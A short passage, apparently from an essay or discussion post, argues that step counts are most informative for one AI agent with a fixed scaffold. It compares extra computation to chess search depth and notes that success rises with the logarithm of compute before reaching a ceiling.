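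The counts are more useful for a single model with a fixed scaffold, where they can show how much extra computation helps, as search depth did for Belle. The reader who raised the chess comparison in the AI Futures Project's discussion noted that success usually rises with the logarithm of computation and then reaches a ceiling. An agent at its ceiling can take ten times as many steps without completing more tasks.
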